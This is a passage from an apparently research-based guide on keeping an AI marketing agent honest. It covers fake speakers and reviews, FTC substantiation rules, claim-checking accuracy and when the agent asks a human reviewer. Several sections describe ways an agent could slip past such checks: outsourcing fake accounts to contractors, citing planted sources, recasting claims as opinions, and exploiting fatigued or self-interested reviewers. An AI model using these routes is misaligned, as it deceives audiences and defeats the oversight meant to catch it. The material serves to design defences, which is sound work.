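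The American rule on reviews doesn't cover invented publicists, because a publicist is neither a reviewer nor a customer giving a testimonial. An invented publicist can still do harm even if the story is true and the founder offered for interview is real, because journalists use names to decide whom to trust and whom to block. *Named* (Waugh, 2026), an investigation for the trade publication Press Gazette, describes senders of dubious press releases who changed email addresses to avoid blocks. Each new invented publicist similarly lets a firm with a bad record start again with journalists. The budgeting app's agent could send the same pitch honestly by signing as the company's AI assistant and naming a human contact.

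### How much outsiders can detect

People who read reviews closely still miss most of the fakes. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid people to write 400 false reviews of Chicago hotels and collected 400 presumably genuine ones from TripAdvisor. Three human judges read 160 of the reviews, half of them false, and were right 53% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They mostly assumed that reviews were genuine, and caught only 19% to 36% of the false ones.

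Software that compared word patterns classified about 90% of the reviews in the same collection correctly. Each test used hotels whose reviews the software had not seen in training, but all the reviews came from the same collection and covered Chicago hotels, so that figure may not carry over to other products or to text from current language models. That accuracy would also be too low for a marketplace where fakes are uncommon. If one review in ten is fake, and the software catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 10% of genuine reviews, half of its flags are wrong.

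Coordinated accounts leave other traces, such as posting the same message at almost the same time. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) looked for such patterns in campaigns that Twitter had already exposed. On average, 74% of a campaign's accounts showed them, while ordinary users almost never did. The method would have missed about a quarter of the accounts. The true share missed is probably higher, because the study covered only campaigns that had been caught, and a language model can easily word every post differently.

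TruHeight's contractor gave rough figures in October 2023, about five months into the work: 97 of the 176 accounts (55%) were still running, and only 15 in 100 comments had been flagged. The contractor was defending its work to an unhappy client, so it had reason to make the numbers look good. But the client's complaint shows that the accounts could be detected, since Facebook and Instagram had suspended almost 50 of them in one week and users were calling them bots.

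Professional editors have missed fake speakers too. Waugh named more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared more than 1,000 times in the British press, often to win links that improve a website's search ranking. These numbers can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many fake experts the editors turned away.

An insider can often tell from one search whether a reviewer is real. Premium Home Service could have looked in its customer database for "Rory Kendall", another of its reviewers. An outsider who doubted him would have had to discover that his photograph belonged to a professor in North Carolina. Google could also see where reviewers' accounts were created, which was hidden from readers and absent from the database. Twelve of 61 suspicious five-star reviews of the company's app appear to have come from accounts created at the same internet address.

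No published study has measured the speaker check's error rate when an agent runs it on its own campaign. For accounts the agent opened itself, misses should be rare if the logs are complete. Most of the risk comes from speakers it did not create. For example, a contractor whose records the agent can't see might supply 20% of the fake speakers in a campaign. If the agent judges those by reading what they wrote, and does as well as the best of the three hotel-review judges, it will miss 64% of them. Its overall miss rate will then be about 13%, even if it catches every other fake.

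Incomplete records cause false alarms. A real user may review the app under a nickname, receive it as a gift or share a partner's subscription. Two customers at one internet address may live together. If 15% of genuine reviewers don't match any customer record, a batch of 200 genuine reviews produces 30 false alarms. For reviews that the company didn't solicit or write, a failed match should prompt a question.

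### Contractors, affiliates and scripts

The easiest way to defeat a check based on the agent's records is to keep the facts out of them. An agent barred from opening fake accounts could hire a "community growth" service and never ask how the growth happens. Similarly, if one AI agent opens accounts and another writes the posts, each may have only some of the facts. Premium Home Service admitted knowing that third parties had created reviews that did not come from customers, while Movchan's clients said they did not know who was writing to journalists on their behalf.

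The law covers some of these arrangements. Agencies and brokers can be liable for the fakes they write or sell, and a company that buys followers is liable if it should have known they were fake. But a company that sees no warning signs may not be liable, which gives it a reason not to check. An agent should treat missing records as a reason to stop.

The useful evidence is a list of every account the contractor will use and who controls it, plus an order number for every customer who will speak. The principal can require this in the contract and contact a random sample of the people listed. Contractors can evidently produce such lists, since TruHeight's contractor created fake accounts and sent the company all their names, with sample comments and activity counts. If a fifth of the speakers are fake, a random sample of ten will include at least one fake speaker about 89% of the time (1 −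 0.8¹⁰).

A second route is to create a source that is independent in name only. The budgeting app's company might fund a "Household Finance Institute" that ranks the app first, or a freelance writer who always recommends it. Futurism's *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (2026) describes four writers, with more than 1,000 articles between them, who often promoted clients of the publicity firm MarketAcross. Press Gazette traced one writer's defunct website to the address of a company with the same founders as MarketAcross. A managing partner denied that its employees ran the profiles, and the address doesn't prove that they did.

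Company registrations, domain records and payments can expose a common owner, but ownership alone doesn't settle whether a reviewer is independent. FTC staff accept that an affiliated institute may review its owner's products if its opinions are independent and the company doesn't misrepresent them. The agent therefore needs to find out who can change the institute's conclusions. It can check whether the institute has published unfavourable reviews of the company's products, and whether anyone at the company saw the ranking before publication and asked for changes. If the website expressly and falsely claims to be independent, disclosing the company's ownership elsewhere won't fix that claim.

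Giving a script to a real person is harder to detect because the agent can truthfully say that the speaker is real. The Digital Forensics drivers were real people, and their photographs proved it. In a less extreme version, the agent drafts praise, sends it to twenty customers with a free month's subscription, and publishes it under the names of those who click "approve". All twenty may have used the app, but some will have approved words that don't describe their experience.

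FTC staff advise businesses not to supply the text of a testimonial without a reasonable basis for thinking it is true of the person giving it. The agent can get that basis by asking the customer open questions, such as what they use the app for and what they dislike about it, and saving the answers before drafting anything. Anyone reviewing the tactic can then compare the published quote with the customer's words. Payment terms are also useful evidence, because an agent that gives customers a free month only after they approve the praise has bought their opinion.

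Scripts can also come from the speaker's own side. *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026) includes an account from staff at Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts. They described business owners who hand their accounts to assistants, who then use ChatGPT to answer journalists' questions on subjects they don't understand. The owner is real and runs the company named, but may never have seen the quote. Checking an identity document would not reveal this, but a short call where the journalist asks the owner to explain the answer probably would. The agent can do the equivalent by refusing to send any quote that the named person hasn't read and confirmed.

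## Are the claims supported, and is the overall impression true?

A message can name its sender honestly and still deceive people about the product. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes an AI-drafted outreach message that credited a lawyer with litigating an appeal he had only written about. The sentence read naturally, and nobody checked it before it went out. Labeling the sender more clearly would not have corrected the error. In the claim check, the agent traces every statement to evidence and then checks whether the message as a whole leaves a true impression.

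### Checking a launch email

Suppose the budgeting app's agent drafts an email in the company's name, with the subject line "Our free budgeting app is here":

> The app connects to 40 banks. You'll never pay an overdraft fee again. People in our trial saved an average of $120 a month. Experts call it the easiest way to budget.

The agent first splits the text into statements that could each be true or false separately, since one sentence may contain several. *FaithLens* (2025) gives the example of a claim that two American statutes, the FTC Act and the Lanham Act, prohibit deceptive advertising. The document offered as evidence discussed only the FTC Act, so the part about the Lanham Act had no support.

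The list must also include what the email implies. An average saving of $120 implies that a typical customer can expect to save about that much, and that the app causes the saving. "Experts call it" implies that more than one expert has tried the app.

The agent then attaches the original evidence to each statement, such as a usage log, the trial data or a customer's own words. A summary or another agent's report doesn't count, as the charity endorsement invented in the AI Village showed. A model can add unsupported claims even when it has the source in front of it. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard for document summaries, where the latest models from four leading AI companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%.

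The checker should use only that evidence. Otherwise, a model could fill a gap in the evidence with its prior assumptions about budgeting apps. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines whether models can support clinical claims with verbatim quotes, forbids its AI judge from using outside knowledge.

Each statement then gets one of three verdicts: supported, unsupported or contradicted. *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its checker to mark a claim as contradicted only if the evidence contains something incompatible with it, and as unsupported if the evidence doesn't address it. The agent has to rewrite or drop a contradicted claim. An unsupported claim may be true, and someone at the company may have the evidence.

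With some invented records, the check might go as follows:

| Sentence | Evidence | Verdict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app connects to 40 banks. | This morning's test reached 40 banks | Supported | None |
| You'll never pay an overdraft fee again. | Logs show 300 users paying overdraft fees after they installed the app | Contradicted (exaggeration) | "It warns you when your balance is low." |
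| People in our trial saved an average of $120 a month. | Of 60 people, three who moved to cheaper homes saved $2,000 each, and the other 57 averaged $21 | Literally supported, but misleading | "In our 60-person trial, the typical saving was about $20 a month." |
| Experts call it the easiest way to budget. | None | Unsupported | Delete, unless the company can name the experts |

The agent checks the new sentences too. The one about low balances needs evidence that the warnings arrive in time. The one about the trial still suggests that the app caused the savings, which the trial can't show because it had no comparison group. The agent should say that there was no comparison group or leave the figure out.

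Finally, the agent reads the whole email and asks what an ordinary reader would conclude from it. The subject line offers a free app, and the opening sentence says that the app connects to banks. Both statements are true, so the agent would find no problem if it checked them separately. But the company charges a monthly fee for the connection, which most readers would assume is free. The email has to mention the fee beside the claim about banks.

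### Evidence before publication

Under American law and the FTC's policy on substantiation, an advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for any objective claim, express or implied, before publishing it. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* describes this basis as "competent and reliable evidence", which must be scientific if the claim is about health benefits or safety features.

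Publishing an objective claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive even if the claim turns out to be true, because the claim implies that the seller has grounds for it. Suppose the agent writes "trusted by 12,000 households" before anyone has counted them, and a later count finds 12,400. The company still broke the law when it published the line, although the FTC may consider the later count when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek.

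The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" or "doctors recommend" needs at least the support those words describe. In other cases, the FTC considers factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. A morning of testing may be enough to support "connects to 40 banks", but not "your money is safe with us".

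The FTC recognises that firms are unlikely to hold evidence for claims they don't believe an advert makes. But it expects them to be aware of reasonable interpretations of the advert and to have evidence for those. The agent therefore needs to list the implied claims before it looks for evidence.

The same duty applies when software writes the copy, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Brands Can Build FTC Compliance Into AI Marketing Campaigns* (2026). For riskier campaigns, the law firm recommends a "claim-support matrix" that lists permitted and prohibited claims, the evidence, the required disclosures and the situations that call for escalation. A marketing agent could consult this matrix before drafting anything.

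The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* requires everyone who takes part directly in marketing a health product, not only the company that makes it, to check that the claims have adequate support. An advertising agency that runs an AI marketing agent for a supplement maker therefore can't rely only on its client's assurance that they do.

### What the whole advert conveys

The FTC judges an advert by its net impression, which is what the whole advert leads reasonable people to believe. It examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because some people read only the headline. Fine print often fails too, because people may not read it. In one case, the FTC objected to weight-loss advertising that promoted unrestricted eating while playing down the need to diet.

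**Selective quotation.** Suppose a reviewer writes, "Brilliant at sorting transactions, but it lost my data twice", and the agent quotes only "Brilliant". A text search would find the quotation in the review, but the FTC's endorsement guides treat an excerpt from a film review as deceptive if it doesn't fairly reflect what the critic wrote. The agent should therefore compare the excerpt with the full review and ask whether the reviewer would accept it as a summary of their opinion.

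A fair quotation can also go out of date. For example, when a paint maker changes its formula, the guides require it to ask a contractor who endorsed the old paint whether he still holds his view before it uses the endorsement again. Software changes far more often than paint, so the agent should record which version of the app each expert reviewed and ask the expert again after any major update.

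**Atypical results.** A real customer may truthfully report saving $2,000 a month, but other people will take this as a sign of what they could save. When an endorser's result is much better than what users typically get, the FTC requires the advert to disclose typical results. To know whether this applies, the agent needs figures for all users. It can't tell what is typical from the stories customers volunteer, because people with unremarkable results rarely write in.

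**False scarcity.** The agent can check "Only 20 places left" like any other factual claim. If the company's staff can set up only 20 more business accounts this month, the claim is supported. If the product is a download with no limit on copies, the number has no basis. "12 people are looking at this plan" needs a live count to support it.

A countdown timer implies that the offer will end when it reaches zero. The agent can compare the timer with the company's price schedule, open the page in a new browser to see whether the clock restarts, and check the price after the deadline. An accurate deadline can also mislead. For example, a company might send each customer a discount code that expires at midnight, then send a new code for the same discount the next morning. Each email is literally true, but customers who hurry to buy think they would otherwise lose the discount.

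The net-impression rule covers these tactics even without a specific law on timers. The FTC has long treated an offer as deceptive if the seller doesn't intend to honour it, as in bait-and-switch selling. But a deadline concerns the future, so the agent's records can't fully confirm that it's real. The agent needs the company's written commitment to change the price, and it should check later that the price changed.

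### How accurately models check claims against documents

Hobbs and Hinson tested several ways to check a claim against its evidence automatically. They used LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by an accompanying document. Their own checker, which combines three models, had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, about the same as the best published system. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught, so guessing would give 50%.

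| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Three models combined | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| Faster model alone | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| General-purpose frontier model alone, on a tenth of the claims | 79.7% | 79.5% |

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the combined checker, but they released the checker's verdicts so that others can verify its score. The labels were already public, so any of the models may have been trained on them.

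The combined checker misses about 23% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags about 18% of supported ones. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one claim in 55% of emails containing four supported claims (1 − 0.819⁴). If 100 of every 1,000 claims were unsupported, it would catch 77 of them and wrongly flag about 163 supported claims, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

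Checking one sentence at a time helps with long texts. In summaries of news articles, the combined checker caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while the faster model, reading each summary as a whole, caught 21. The combined checker caught many of the extra claims by isolating one wrong detail in an otherwise correct summary. Marketing emails, too, often contain one wrong detail in otherwise correct text.

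But the combined checker's strictness also led it to reject 29% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 12% for the faster model. It often did so because of a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. Marketing copy is full of paraphrases, so an agent can expect many such false alarms. Accuracy also varies with the subject. On answers to questions written by specialists, all the leading systems scored only about 60%.

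These figures apply when the checker has the right document. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested how well older models could judge 61,514 claims as true or false. The best, GPT-4o, was 73% accurate but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so the accuracy figure must exclude those.

A model may also flag a claim because it sounds like advertising. In an example from *E-VAds* (2026), a benchmark of e-commerce videos, a small model flagged "pure cashmere" as a possible exaggeration, although it was a factual description of the material. A checker should look for evidence about the cashmere before flagging the word "pure".

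### How well models spot misleading implications

Noticing that a true message misleads is a separate skill. In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) tested five models on 2,216 public messages, mostly political, that fact-checkers had investigated. The models saw each message with a short description of its context, but not the fact-checkers' evidence. Outright fabrication was the main problem in only about 16% of the misleading messages. More often, the message encouraged a conclusion that the evidence didn't justify, exaggerated something, or left out an important fact.

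The models were good at predicting what readers would conclude. GPT-5.6 Sol's description fully matched the reference answer in 91% of cases, and Claude Fable 5's did in 97%. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to prepare the reference material, which people then verified, so its score may be too high.

The models were much worse at identifying how a message misled. Yi scored them from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. For omission, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.28 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.46. They also did badly at recognising messages that weren't misleading (0.18 and 0.39). Only 63 messages in the collection confirmed an accurate claim, so these scores are weak evidence of how often either model would flag ordinary honest adverts.

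A marketing agent can ask a model what readers will conclude from the launch email, add that conclusion to the list of claims, and check it against the company's records. The model would only have to predict that readers will think the bank connection is free. The agent can then check the price list, which shows that it isn't.

Instructions that explain how people imply things help less reliably. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) tested small models on remarks that break the usual rules of conversation, such as the rules to be relevant and to say enough. An explanation of the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of these rules raised one model's accuracy from 56% to 68%, but two others became slightly less accurate.

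A message can also mislead through the way it presents its facts, even if it includes all of them. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 models three favourable and three unfavourable facts about each of 160 decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and another for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up.

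The models included nearly 99% of the unfavourable facts even when they had a goal, so a check that only counted facts would have found almost nothing wrong. But 11 of the 12 models moved favourable facts significantly closer to the beginning, and all 12 described the facts in more favourable terms. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it seem small. The shifts were among the strongest in finance and close to zero for most models in law.

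These results don't give a rate of deception, because putting good news first doesn't necessarily deceive anyone and another small model judged the wording. But the experiment's design suggests a useful test, in which the agent asks a model for a neutral summary of the same records, leaves the sales goal out of the prompt, and compares the summary with the advert. If the monthly fee is in the summary's second sentence but the advert's last line, the agent should review the advert.

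### Ways around the claim check

An agent can make a false claim harder to check by making it vaguer. The instructions for the AI evaluator in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) list "weasel words" such as "many" and "might", along with anonymous authorities such as "experts believe". If the check rejects "saves you $120 a month", the agent might write "could save you hundreds". The check can catch this if it tests the strongest meaning a reasonable reader would take from the words. It is of little use for "high-quality materials", a phrase El and Zou place in a grey area because it isn't demonstrably false but can inflate customers' expectations. The check can't test phrases with no factual content, though these may be harmless.

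An agent could also avoid the check by rewriting a factual claim as an opinion. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) leaves interpretive judgements, such as a "constructive" view of Home Depot, out of its error rate because there is no single fact to compare them with. This exclusion is reasonable for measuring factual errors, but an agent that knew about such an exemption could put "we believe" in front of every doubtful claim. The FTC acts against opinions that misrepresent their basis or that people reasonably take as statements of fact. "We believe this is the cheapest budgeting app" implies that the company has compared prices, and the agent can check whether it has.

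The check is weaker against planted sources. Suppose a contractor publishes a blog post stating that 12,000 households trust the app, and the agent cites the post. A model that compares the email with the post will correctly classify the claim as supported. Benchmarks such as LLM-AggreFact measure only this kind of agreement, so a high score doesn't show that a checker can recognise a bad source.

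The agent has to trace the figure back to whoever counted the households. Hobbs and Hinson's checker counts evidence with a shared origin only once, so five articles based on one press release would not count as five confirmations. *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a study of deceptive evidence, has a model explain how a piece of evidence would change public belief in the claim and issue a warning if the evidence has a hidden purpose. These precautions may expose a post that appeared the day before the campaign, but they are unlikely to expose a false spreadsheet that the company put in its own files.

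Omissions are the hardest to catch because there is no sentence to check. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) looks for them in news by comparing an article with related material and writing out the fact that seems to be missing. A marketing agent could compare its advert with refund requests, complaints and customers' reasons for cancelling in the same way. If a third of those who cancel mention the connection fee, an advert that leaves it out is probably misleading.

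This works only if the agent can see those records. A company can defeat the check by withholding unfavourable results from it, as the drug company does with the dermatologist in the FTC's example. The agent can reduce this risk by asking for a list of every trial the company has run, including unfinished ones, and treating a refusal as a reason not to publish the result.

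## When should the agent ask a human?

An agent will often finish its checks without a clear answer. Someone at the company may have counted the 12,000 households but never shared the file. Or the agent may be unsure whether a significant minority of readers would mistake an accurate comparison page for an independent review. Asking a human about every small doubt would save its principal little work, but if the agent never asked, its audience would bear the consequences of its mistakes.

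### Comparing the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat the choice as a comparison of two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right to go ahead. A human review costs *c*, whatever the reviewer decides. Going ahead costs nothing if the agent is right and *w* if it is wrong, so its average cost is (1 − *p*)*w*. The agent should ask when

(1 − *p*)*w* > *c*,

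which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c*/*w*.

Suppose a review takes $5 of a manager's time and a deceptive post does $500 of damage. The confidence threshold for acting without review is 1 − 5/500, or 99%, so the agent should ask whenever it sees more than a 1% chance of being wrong. At a 3% chance, going ahead costs $15 on average, three times as much as asking. At 0.5%, it costs $2.50, so the review isn't worth $5.

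The cost of a review includes any money lost through delay. If waiting until Monday for an answer would lose $45 worth of publicity, *c* rises to $50 and the agent should ask only if the chance of error is above 10%. An agent under pressure to get results could easily overstate that loss, so the principal should set the figure in advance.

The agent should ask a human only when the human might know or judge something that the agent can't. Invented testimonials don't meet that condition, so the agent should refuse them without asking.

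### What a mistake costs

The $500 in the example is the hardest number to estimate. It depends on how many people the message reaches, how much a false belief costs each of them, and whether anyone can undo the damage. One way to combine these is

*w* = *L* + *N* × *q* × *h* × (1 − *s*),

where *L* is the company's own loss, *N* is the number of people reached, *q* is the share misled, *h* is the harm to each of them, and *s* is the share of that harm that a correction would undo.

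Suppose the budgeting app's agent sends 20,000 people an email that leaves out the fee for connecting a bank. If the email misleads 20% of them, at a cost of $10 each, the harm is $40,000. A correction the next day might undo a quarter of that, leaving $30,000. The company expects to lose another $500 in complaints and legal risk. If a human review costs $5, an agent that counts everyone's losses should ask for one when the chance of error is above about 1 in 6,100. An agent that counts only the company's losses would ask only once the chance reached 1 in 100. Economists call the uncounted harm an externality, because it falls on people outside the transaction between the agent and its principal.

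No agent can reliably tell a 0.01% chance of error from a 0.1% chance, so in practice the calculation means that a human should review every mass email. One $5 review covers all 20,000 copies. Individual forum replies cost more to review per reader, but the agent can delete a reply after ten people have seen it, whereas it can't recall an email or a false claim that a journalist has published.

### How well models judge when to ask

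DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models follow anything like this rule. They used eight models from four families, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. None of the eight was a leading model by late 2026. The models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task, on accidents involving self-driving cars, served as a separate check. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a human.

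A model may ask a human only rarely because it is confident or because it tolerates a high risk of error. To separate these two causes, the researchers usually told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule had been in similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate to a human half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so they would probably escalate more than half the time even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

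Under the basic rule, a threshold of 53% makes sense if a mistake costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% if it costs 11 times as much. In the $500 post example, a mistake costs 100 times as much. A company that gave the job to GPT-5-mini without further instructions would get an agent that asked a human far too rarely.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy information and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. This is indirect evidence, since a model may escalate for other reasons. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual averages were between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too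 high on toxic comments.

Overconfidence lowers the agent's effective threshold for acting without asking. If the right threshold is 99% and the agent overestimates its accuracy by 5 points, it will act without asking whenever its true chance of being right is at least 94%. At 94%, it accepts an average loss of $30 to save the $5 cost of a review.

The researchers then tried to improve two models' decisions. They set the cost of a mistake at four times the cost of a review, which makes the correct threshold 75%, and counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and asking:

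| Help given | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation brought it to almost 100%, even on the film task, which the examples hadn't covered. Without the accuracy information, it fell to about 84% across a range of penalties, and to between 48% and 68% when the penalty for a mistake was four times that for a review. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, then did the arithmetic correctly. A marketing agent would have the same problem, because nobody can tell it in advance how often its judgements about a particular kind of advert are right. The principal has to supply that probability as well as teach the agent the rule.

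### Setting a threshold from reviewed cases

The agent could estimate that probability from a sample of its decisions that people have already judged. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes collecting such a sample before the AI acts alone. In its system, one model drafts an answer while another scores it from 0 to 1 and suggests changes, for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets the score an answer needs and the number of rounds allowed. The method approves a rule only if expert judgements show, with 90% confidence, that no more than a chosen share of released answers is wrong. If no rule qualifies, every answer goes to a human.

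Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, using graded benchmark answers in place of experts' judgements. They set the error limit at 5%. After 1,000 evaluations, the system released only 2.5% of new answers on average, because in 27 of 30 trials it approved no rule. After 5,000 evaluations, it released 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

Relying on the checking model alone worked badly. Rules that released an answer after several consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 let through 77% to 87% of answers, but 5.7% to 8.2% of those were wrong. Requiring several perfect scores in a row kept errors down but released at most 1.3% of answers. An agent that skips human review because another model gave a high confidence score could therefore exceed its error limit without detecting it.

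On a harder set of questions, the method approved no rule at the 5% limit, even after 800 evaluations. One rule had an error rate of only about 1.5% in the calibration data, but 800 evaluations spread over several possible rules were too few to prove it was safe. The number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between a rule's error rate and the limit, so halving the gap roughly quadruples that number.

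A company that wanted 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of its marketing agent's unreviewed tactics were deceptive would need to check about 230 of them and find none deceptive (0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.10). This assumes that it tests a single release rule. The 1% limit would apply to the average, so tactics that only just passed could be deceptive more often. The evidence would no longer apply if the company changed the model or gave the agent a tougher sales target, because Cho and Sun's guarantee assumes that the system stays fixed and the tasks keep coming from the same source.

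### Reviewers who tire or miss things

The basic rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer approves a share *a* of the deceptive tactics they see, a review prevents only the remaining share of the harm, and the agent should ask when

(1 − *p*)*w*(1 − *a*) > *c*.

That share can be large. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an AI agent. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Volunteers who saw an ordinary, brief approval prompt approved 55% of those forbidden actions. With that error rate, the threshold for asking about the $500 post rises from a 1% chance of error to 2.2%. A careless reviewer is therefore a reason to ask less often, but it's better to improve the review because asking less often lets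 more deception through.

Reviewers may also become less reliable the more often the agent asks. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. If the limit is 25 requests, reliability is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th. Turan applied this simulation to 125 actions by a coding agent, such as installing software or deleting files, which a language model had scored for risk. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%.

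Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue built into the model. Turan did no study with real reviewers and labelled all 125 actions alone. In a separate test of agreement, a language model played all three reviewers. The simulation shows that too many requests could reduce safety, but not how many are too many for a marketing manager.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that the approval process contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. These reports show that people do stop reviewing, but not how often they would catch a problem if they continued.

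At lower volumes, asking more often may help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or denied every action. Another set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach.

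People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, so most rules sent the decision back to a person. They then approved most of what the agent asked for. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under standing rules, a human had approved 133. The two designs differed in more than the number of prompts, so Yan's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking more often. It also suggests that case-by-case approval is unreliable, since the group that reviewed every action still let through roughly 40% of the overreach.

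A company can test its reviewers by occasionally adding to their queue a tactic that it knows is deceptive and will never run. If they catch nine in ten of these in the morning but only half by late afternoon, the agent is asking too often. The company can then stop the agent from asking about the least risky tactics, or find more reviewers. These steps also matter if the combined checks produce many false alarms.

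### Reviewers who gain from the deception

In most of these experiments, a reviewer who approved a bad action hadn't noticed the problem. In marketing, the reviewer may understand the tactic and approve it because it will make money. Suppose an email would earn the company $2,000, cost it an average of $500 in complaints and legal risk, and cost its audience $30,000. A reviewer who considers only the company's money will approve it, and a clearer explanation won't change that. The supplement company TruHeight, for example, allegedly already had its contractor's list of fake accounts, so it would have learned nothing new from a warning about them.

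The agent therefore has to choose whom to ask as well as when:

| Reviewer | Best suited to answer | Interest in the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, such as a marketing manager | Facts about the product, customers and contracts | Gains from sales and may have a target to meet | May approve deception that pays |
| Compliance officer | Whether the evidence and disclosures meet legal standards | Works for the company, but has the job of preventing violations | May judge the risk of getting caught instead of the harm |
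| Outside reviewer | How the message looks to someone with nothing to gain | Little, if the fee doesn't depend on approval | Knows only what the company shows them and may want repeat work |

The agent should ask the manager where the 12,000 figure came from, because it can check whether the count exists. But the manager is a poor judge of whether readers would mind an undisclosed payment, so the agent should ask someone without a sales target about that. In a small firm where one person is owner, marketer and compliance officer, only an outsider qualifies. Even at $50 instead of $5, an outside review of the email to 20,000 people would be worth buying if the chance of error were above about 0.16%.

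For tactics that could do serious harm, the company can require two people to approve. If each would wrongly approve 24% of deceptive tactics, and their mistakes were independent, only about 6% would get past both. If each approved 86% of honest tactics, only about 74% of those would get both approvals. But if one reviewer is the principal and approves anything profitable, that approval gives no protection, and 24% of deceptive tactics will still get through. The reviewers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent if both read the same misleading summary.

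Some intermediaries have their own legal reason to object to a deceptive tactic. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, advertising agencies, public relations firms, review brokers and similar businesses may be liable for creating or spreading endorsements that they "know or should know are deceptive". They may also be liable for running adverts without necessary disclosures, or for hiring and directing endorsers who fail to make them. An agency that runs an AI marketing agent for its clients therefore can't assume that a client's approval protects it. It is less clear whether a company that only supplies the software could be liable.

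Under the guides, advertisers themselves should instruct their endorsers, monitor them and correct violations. Doing this in good faith reduces the risk of enforcement but doesn't eliminate it. A written escalation can help show that a company monitors its campaigns. But if the agent warned that a testimonial was fake and a manager approved it anyway, the record is strong evidence that the company knew. Some companies may therefore prefer an agent that doesn't ask in writing, but avoiding the question is not a safe defence, because the guides also cover what an intermediary *should* know.

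### When a human approves a deceptive tactic

The agent should refuse to carry out a plainly deceptive tactic even if a human approves it. Approval doesn't change what the audience will believe, and the human has no authority to consent on the audience's behalf. The human can still decide how much to spend, which tone to use and whether to accept a commercial risk.

The agent should first check whether the reviewer's approval includes a new fact. If the reviewer says the customer is real and gives her order number, the agent has reason to run the speaker check again. If the reviewer offers no new fact and says only that "everyone does this", the agent should tell the principal that it won't run the tactic, explain why in a sentence or two, offer an honest alternative and continue with the rest of the campaign. It should not secretly weaken the tactic or pretend to have run it.

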